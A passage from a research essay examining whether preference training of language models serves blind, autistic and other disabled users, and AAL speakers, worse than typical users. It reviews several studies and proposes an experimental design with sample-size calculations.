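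The model also uses stored facts where they don't belong. After one participant mentioned needing a wheelchair on a trip, the model recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company in every answer, whether or not the question was about transport. Another had explained that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. The model now ends each suggestion to drink water with a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. A third, who does research for clients, found that the model had attributed a client's details to the participant.

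Five participants described other times when a model overlooked a physical limitation they had stated. One of them has muscular dystrophy and had discussed it with the model at length. When they told the model they felt unwell, it suggested they get up and take a walk.

The remedy also depends on users knowing what to ask for. Most of these participants had used chatbots for more than a year, and several worked in software or assistive technology, yet one learned only during the interview that chatbots have memory. Someone who has recently lost their sight may not know which keyboard shortcuts exist. A person with an intellectual disability may find a text hard without being able to say why. Naming the diagnosis is easier, but the model then has to infer what the user needs, which can introduce stereotypes.

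A model could ask the user what would help. One participant observed that people ask about disability but AI doesn't. But most of the autistic workers who compared GPT-4 with a human adviser found the human's follow-up questions off-putting. If typical raters feel the same way, preference training could discourage models from asking the questions that would help users who can't say what they need.

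### How much of the opposing view survives

The fifth premise is too strong if it means that stating a need never helps. Models do find step-free venues and put commands in boxes that are easy to copy. Needs that a user can express as a rule, such as "give every step as a keystroke", support the opposing view most strongly, and better instruction-following should help with them. The benchmarks may understate how well disclosure works, because they mostly supply a label such as "I am autistic", while many users describe what they want. But stating a need plainly hasn't always been enough. Blind people who coached ChatGPT's live video feature usually found that it went back to visual instructions.

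The claim that no special training data are required has less support. Two studies tried to improve answers with instructions alone. Panda and colleagues gave two small models a list of assistive technologies for vision, hearing and speech impairments. Scores for speech impairments rose in 9 of 12 combinations of model and field, but scores for vision rose in only one and fell in eight. No score changed by more than 0.64 points out of 10. Dash and colleagues told four small models to cover all nine types of disability where relevant, and coverage rose only from 51–58% to 56–61%. Larger models might follow such instructions better.

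None of these studies trained a model on comparisons in which users state their needs, so they can't show whether preference training causes the failures or better preference data would fix them. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that models are trained on few examples of disabled people asking expert questions, but they didn't examine any training data.

Even a model that handled every disclosure well would leave out people who prefer not to disclose a disability and people who don't know what to ask for. They get the default answer, so it still matters whose preferences shaped that answer.

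## How to run the test, and what it would show about other minorities

To find out whose preferences shaped a model's default answers, researchers would have to control its training. They could make three copies of an open model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second on typical raters' choices between pairs of answers, and train the third on disabled raters' choices between the same pairs. Each copy would then answer new questions twice, once with a plain statement of the user's need, such as "I use a screen reader", and once without. Disabled and non-disabled people would try to use the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

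| Comparison | Premise it tests | Result that would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and disabled raters' choices between the same answers | People without a need misjudge what serves those who have it | Both groups pick the same answers, and those answers work |
| Training data with 2%, 16% and 50% disabled raters | Pooling favours the majority | A 2% share is enough to change the model |
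| Before and after training on typical raters' choices | The resulting models serve disabled users worse | The gap between disabled and other users stays the same or shrinks |
| Need stated and unstated | Stating the need does not repair this | Stating it closes the gap |

Comparing the copy trained on typical raters' choices with the one trained on disabled raters' choices would show how much the raters matter overall. Developers could settle the premise that few raters have the need by publishing who their raters are, without running an experiment.

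### Separating the effect of preference training

Training can improve a model for disabled users and still widen the gap between them and other users. Suppose it raises the share of tasks that sighted people finish from 60% to 85%, and the share that blind people finish from 40% to 50%. The gap grows from 20 points to 35. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found a similar pattern across English dialects when it tested how well models predicted the correct guess in transcripts of a guessing game. Further training improved some models' results for American, Indian and Nigerian English, but American English gained most. Part of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, so researchers should also test the model before that stage.

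*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to trace an effect through the stages of training. The study measured how closely replies matched the user's variety of English in 10 families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. On its scale, 0 means no matching and 1 means that replies differ as much as the users' requests do. One model's score for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after DPO. Researchers could run a similar test for blind users by counting the visual instructions in replies after each stage.

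Kou and colleagues also retrained a small model with extra preference pairs that rewarded replies in Singlish or in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference on dialect features that the pairs hadn't covered. Adding 60,000, which made up a third of all the pairs, increased matching in all four training runs, but by 0.090 in one run and only 0.023 in another. A study of disabled raters' data would therefore need to test several amounts of data, with several runs of each. Otherwise, researchers could mistake too little data, or an unlucky run, for evidence that the raters' data makes no difference.

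Even a large amount of data may not undo what a model learned earlier. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 preference examples into African American Language (AAL), and training on them shifted a model's biases only slightly. But the translated examples kept the original raters' choices, so they couldn't show what AAL speakers prefer.

Training on the 60,000 pairs also made the model use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. Kou and colleagues avoided this by adding pairs that rewarded Standard English for those users and penalized overdoing the dialect for others. Similar pairs for blind users would reward answers that give keystrokes when the prompt mentions a screen reader, and the ordinary answer when it doesn't. But this would teach the model to ignore blind users who don't mention one, so researchers should also try rewarding answers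 that give both the button and the keystroke.

A cheaper measure needs no new ratings. Researchers write two answers that differ only in whether they give keystrokes or name a button, and see how preference training changes the probability of each:

need bonus = [Δ(keystrokes | stated) − Δ(button | stated)] − [Δ(keystrokes | unstated) − Δ(button | unstated)]

Δ is the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability, divided by the answer's length. A positive bonus means that training made the model more responsive to the stated need. Kou and colleagues used the equivalent measure for dialects and found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish in all 10 model families, although the models answered nearly everyone in Standard English. They chose this analysis after seeing some of the data, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in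 only two families. The measure can detect an effect that isn't visible in the models' answers, but it doesn't test whether people can use those answers.

### Measuring whether the answers work

Blind participants should try each task with their own screen reader and browser, and someone should check the result, because a user may not know that a step failed. People learn from their first attempt at a task, so researchers should randomly assign which answer each person gets. For people with intellectual disabilities, comprehension questions should come first, because choices in the text-simplification study were close to chance. AAC users could review a sample of sentences later and say which ones expressed what they meant.

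Participants should also choose between answers before and after trying them. If they choose differently afterwards, the first choice was a poor guide to what would help.

A single result for all disabled people could hide large differences between disabilities. In a social bias test reported in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer for 43.2% of questions about autistic people and 62.5% of those about people with cerebral palsy. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) recommended that developers document whether disabled people took part in data collection and testing, and list known limitations for each group.

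### How many people the study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether blind people prefer one model's answers to another's. If there is no preference, each model wins 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent judgements they need is

n = ( 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4) )² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

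Judgements by the same person are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will keep choosing them. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9. The study then needs about 1,145 judgements from 23 people.

| Judgements per person | Total judgements | People |
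|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 369 | 37 |
| 50 | 1,145 | 23 |
| 100 | 2,115 | 22 |
| 400 | 7,935 | 20 |

Collecting more than about 50 judgements from each person adds very little, and the study would need at least 20 people however many judgements each one made. A pilot study should check the assumed correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person, since a correlation of 0.2 would raise the number of people needed from 23 to 42. Judgements of the same pair of answers are also correlated, so the study should use many different pairs.

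These figures are for one group and one comparison, and researchers need to calculate the sample size for task success separately. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who finish a task, they need 388 independent attempts with each model's answers. They need only 42 per model to detect a rise from 30% to 60%, and differences that large are plausible when one answer depends on sight and the other doesn't.

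### AD4EDU, the nearest attempt

*AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) combined accessibility rules, blind people's choices and preference training in one project. The project produced audio descriptions for recorded university lectures. These descriptions tell blind students what is on a slide when the lecturer says only "this term here". Of the project's 45 rules, 24 came from professional guidelines and 21 filled gaps specific to lectures. One blind or low-vision university employee reviewed 13 of the rules.

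Four blind or low-vision raters, all unpaid volunteers, each judged the same 400 pairs of AI-written descriptions. In 250 pairs, the descriptions differed only in whether they followed a particular type of rule. The other 150 pairs each contained two ordinary descriptions of the same moment. Raters could listen to the descriptions or read them with a screen reader, and could call them equally good. They were asked which would serve "a blind student" better, so even these raters were partly judging for somebody else.

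The raters agreed little with one another, with an alpha of 0.14. When two raters both had a preference, they agreed 70.4% of the time on pairs that differed by one rule, but only 52.8% on ordinary pairs. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 score the descriptions against the rules. Its scores matched the raters' choices much more often for some types of rule than for others.

| Type of rule | Example of breaking it | Choices that matched the rule-based scores |
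|---|---|---|
| Pointing language | "The cursor moves to them", without naming the centrioles | 89.1% |
| Terminology | Naming Layer 1 when the lecturer points to Layer 2 | 82.5% |
| Accuracy | Adding an exact measurement that the slide doesn't show | 60.0% |
| Style | Beginning with "The slide shows" | 56.9% |
| Repetition | Repeating a definition the lecturer gives | 48.6% |
| Length | Reading out a whole equation when the lecturer points to one symbol | 16.5% |

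The raters usually preferred the longer description that the rules penalized, as blind and low-vision people did with image descriptions on Wikipedia. A student who cannot see the equation may well want to hear all of it. But the raters heard each description on its own. In a real lecture, a long description would overlap with the lecturer's speech, because the typical pause lasted half a second and a 25-word description takes about 10 seconds at 150 words a minute. The study doesn't show whether students would still want the longer version if it made them miss the next sentence.

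The results give limited support to the premise that others misjudge what blind people need. Two AI judges predicted an individual blind rater's choices 65.6% and 67.4% of the time, about as well as the other three blind raters did (64.1%). On the 57 pairs where all four raters agreed, every AI judge matched them more than 87% of the time. The study included no sighted raters for comparison.

Psychias and Gao then used DPO to train seven open models, two of them in two versions, on 3,052 other pairs. Preference training did not reliably improve on supervised fine-tuning. By the simplest automatic check, all nine models followed the rules less well than before DPO. AI judges that scored descriptions one at a time mostly gave higher marks after DPO, but two AI judges that compared descriptions directly found no clear winner. *DiaLLM* (2026) similarly found that no preference method reliably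 improved on supervised fine-tuning when adapting models to English dialects.

None of the models learned from blind people's preferences, so this doesn't show that those preferences are useless for training. An AI judge ranked the ordinary training pairs, and the rules determined the winner in the rest. The judge reversed its verdict on 14.7% of the ordinary pairs when the descriptions appeared in the opposite order. Blind people also didn't compare the models before and after DPO or answer questions about the lectures.

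With only four raters, the study is also weak evidence about blind people in general. If each rater's judgements had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the 1,600 judgements would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones, which could reliably detect only preferences of about 72% or more. The preference for length was larger than that, but it still came from only four people.

### Constraints, defaults and personal settings

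Psychias and Gao suggest sorting the rules into three layers, a proposal they call a hypothesis. The rule to name what the lecturer points to would be fixed. Conventions about terminology, brevity and delivery would be defaults that professionals could revise. Students would choose how much length and repetition they want.

The division keeps access needs from being traded off against tastes in a single reward. A developer could check constraints directly, use preference training for the defaults, and let people change the rest, which would also leave less for preference training to get wrong.

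Agreement between the raters and the rules is a poor way to decide which rules should be constraints, though. The raters sided with the accuracy rules only 60% of the time, but nobody would make accuracy optional. A listener often can't tell that a measurement is invented. Naming the wrong layer of a network is also a factual error, so at least some terminology rules should be constraints. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a related danger in labelling tasks. In a study it cites, strict definitions produced good agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Whether students can follow the lecture is a better test of a constraint than rater agreement.

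Description length may also be better handled by the default than by personal settings. If most blind students want longer descriptions, developers should make those the default instead of asking each student to change a setting. Personal settings are most useful where people's preferences differ, and they help only the people who find them.

### What makes a group a good test

The sixth premise is that failure with disabled users is evidence of failure with other minorities. A good test group has needs that clearly differ from those of typical raters, outcomes that researchers can check, and members they can recruit.

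| Group | Needs that differ | Outcomes researchers can check | Members they can recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind screen-reader users | Yes, wherever an answer relies on sight | Whether the person finishes the task | Yes |
| People with intellectual disabilities | Yes | Whether they understand the text | Yes, with support |
| AAC users | Yes | Partly, because only the user knows what they meant | Yes, but taking part costs them more time |
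| AAL speakers | In being understood, and perhaps in style | Whether the answer fits the question | Yes |
| A religious minority | Mainly on questions of value | Seldom | Yes |

Blind users meet these criteria best, which makes them a good group to test for failures but not necessarily a typical minority. If preference training serves people whose needs are rare and very different, it can probably serve people whose needs are of the same kind but closer to the average. A failure is weaker evidence about this second group, because the model may still serve them well.

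### Treviranus's case for starting at the margins

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, makes the best-known case for a wider lesson. In *We Count*, a talk from the COVID-19 pandemic, she argues that disabled people are the "stress testers" of our systems. In 2015 she tested models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections, using the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards. Every model would have driven on. The developers told her to come back when the models had seen more wheelchair users. When she did, the models would still have run her friend over, and with greater confidence, because they had learned that wheelchairs move forwards.

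Treviranus pictures human needs as a starburst. About 80% of them cluster in the central 20% of the space, and the rest are scattered far from the centre and from one another. A system that learns from averages works well for people in the middle and badly for people at the edges, whatever the reason they are there. More data of the usual kind makes this worse. She therefore thinks disabled people reveal a general fault in how statistical systems treat small minorities. One of her experiments, the "lawnmower of justice", cuts off the top of the bell curve so that a model can't gain by focusing mainly on people who resemble one another.

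She also argues that designing for the edges benefits everyone. In *Inclusive Design*, an essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, she writes that systems designed this way cope better with change and cost less in the long run because nobody has to rebuild them.

The wheelchair story illustrates a real mechanism, similar to how a reward model becomes falsely confident when more raters share a bias. But the story covers only one scenario, and its models had to recognize movement and involved no preference training. The 80/20 split seems to be more an illustration than a measurement. Treviranus explains in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* that it comes from asking people she meets what they need to thrive, but she gives no figures that would let others check it.

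### Differences among disabled people

Disabled people are a demanding test because they vary so much, but this also makes it hard to generalize from the results. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) cites the view that disability is the most varied of the characteristics British equality law protects. It also quotes earlier researchers' warning that AI systems may treat small disability groups as outliers even when the data include them. If a result for blind users doesn't hold for people with intellectual disabilities, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a linguistic minority.

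Treviranus uses the same variety to criticize standard statistics. In her view, the usual methods require a uniform group, so researchers dismiss harm to outliers as insignificant or anecdotal. The sample-size calculation above is open to this criticism. If half of blind users want long descriptions and half want short ones, the average is 50% and the study finds no preference. Reporting each person's choices would help, though 50 judgements per person reveal only fairly strong preferences, because someone choosing at random will usually pick a given side between 36% and 64% of the time. Researchers should also describe serious failures individually. If one blind person deletes a file by following an answer, that is enough to show the answer is dangerous, without a significance test.

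Needs can also conflict. For *Designing for Collective Access*, Tang and Piper (2026) spent six months with a Californian water-sports charity that had grown from a small blind team into an organization for people with a range of disabilities. The charity tried texting, which suited blind members, and more structured tools such as Slack, but no single tool served everyone. Using several at once included more people but scattered the conversation. *Towards softerware* (2025) describes a similar conflict over charts, where patterns that duplicate the information in colours help some readers but make the chart harder to read for others.

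A chatbot can avoid many of these conflicts by giving each person a different answer in private. The conflicts return when people share a document or a developer has to choose one default. Tang and Piper see such conflicts as useful because they reveal whose needs an organization has been neglecting. Because needs can conflict, a gain for blind users doesn't necessarily mean a gain for disabled people as a whole, so the test needs a separate result for each group.

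### Needs, values and the people who take the test

Being able to find a button is different from believing that abortion is wrong. Kraus and Kroll arrange labelling tasks on a scale that helps explain the difference. At one end are things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement is usually error. At the other are judgements that draw on people's experience and beliefs, where disagreement is information worth keeping. Checking whether every step has a keystroke belongs at the observable end, while judging whether a remark is patronizing belongs near the other.

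Results about keystrokes might carry over to other practical needs, such as those of people who read English as a second language. They are weak evidence about religious or political minorities, for whom there may be no task to finish and no rule for deciding which answer is better. Studies of how chatbots talk about disability are a closer comparison for these groups, because disabled people disagree about tone partly due to differing values.

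There is also a moral objection to using disabled people as a warning system for everyone else, because the people who supply the warning can suffer badly for it and gain little. Forlano (2026), in *Living in an Algorithmic Error*, describes years of living with an automated insulin pump that made her body a "testbed". In one month it gave her 286 alerts, 221 of which were instructions to look after the machine. She calls such devices "canaries in the coal mine", but she also reports lost sleep and exhaustion.

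*Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI projects often limit disabled people to supplying training data or giving feedback afterwards, with little say over what developers build. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) similarly criticizes projects that invite minority communities to take part only after someone else has defined success. Treviranus largely agrees and, according to This is HCD, which interviewed her, wants people with lived experience of disability to help frame the problem from the start.

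This objection should change how researchers run the study. Disabled people should help choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, and researchers should pay them for their time. Participants should also get something they can use, such as a better model or a public list of failures. The study would then be worth running for their sake even if researchers learned nothing about anyone else.

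### A comparison with African American Language

Other minorities can also be tested directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate them from mainstream American English into African American Language (AAL). They then checked how often 17 reward models scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher, but it scored the answer "1234" higher when the prompt was in AAL.

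The reward models also favoured mainstream English in replies to AAL prompts, but this is less clearly a failure. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less desirable than one that used standard English, including on trustworthiness. A model that avoids AAL in its replies may be giving many AAL speakers what they want. Being understood when they ask a question in AAL is closer to an access need.

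Translation may account for some of the results. AAL speakers had judged text from one of the translation tools only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used human-written texts, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored AAL higher. Those texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so this comparison isn't a fair replacement for the main test, but it weakens the claim that reward models generally score AAL lower.

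The study supports the idea that preference-trained systems can serve another minority worse, and relevant data is scarce here too. Kou and colleagues found that their dialect detectors flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in one preference dataset as African American Language (AAL). But the mechanism differs from the one in the keystroke example, where the reward model has no information about who is asking. An AAL speaker's dialect is visible in the prompt, and the reward model still makes more mistakes. To work around the problem, a blind user can add a sentence about a screen reader, but an AAL speaker would have to stop writing in AAL.

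Preference training may also leave a model with abilities that don't show in its default answers. In tests by Kou and colleagues, one model that had undergone preference training with DPO used features of African American Language (AAL) at 57% of their natural rate when asked to, but at less than 1% by default. This fits the opposing view that preference training mainly sets a style that can be changed, although such imitations may also contain stereotypes.

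To test whether failures for blind users predict failures for AAL speakers, researchers could run the before-and-after comparison on many models with both groups and see whether performance drops most for both groups in the same models. Finding failures for each group separately wouldn't show this. Researchers would also have to allow for overall ability, since a weak model may serve everyone badly. If the drops are still correlated, results for disabled users could give early warning of problems for some other minorities. Otherwise, developers will have to test each group separately.
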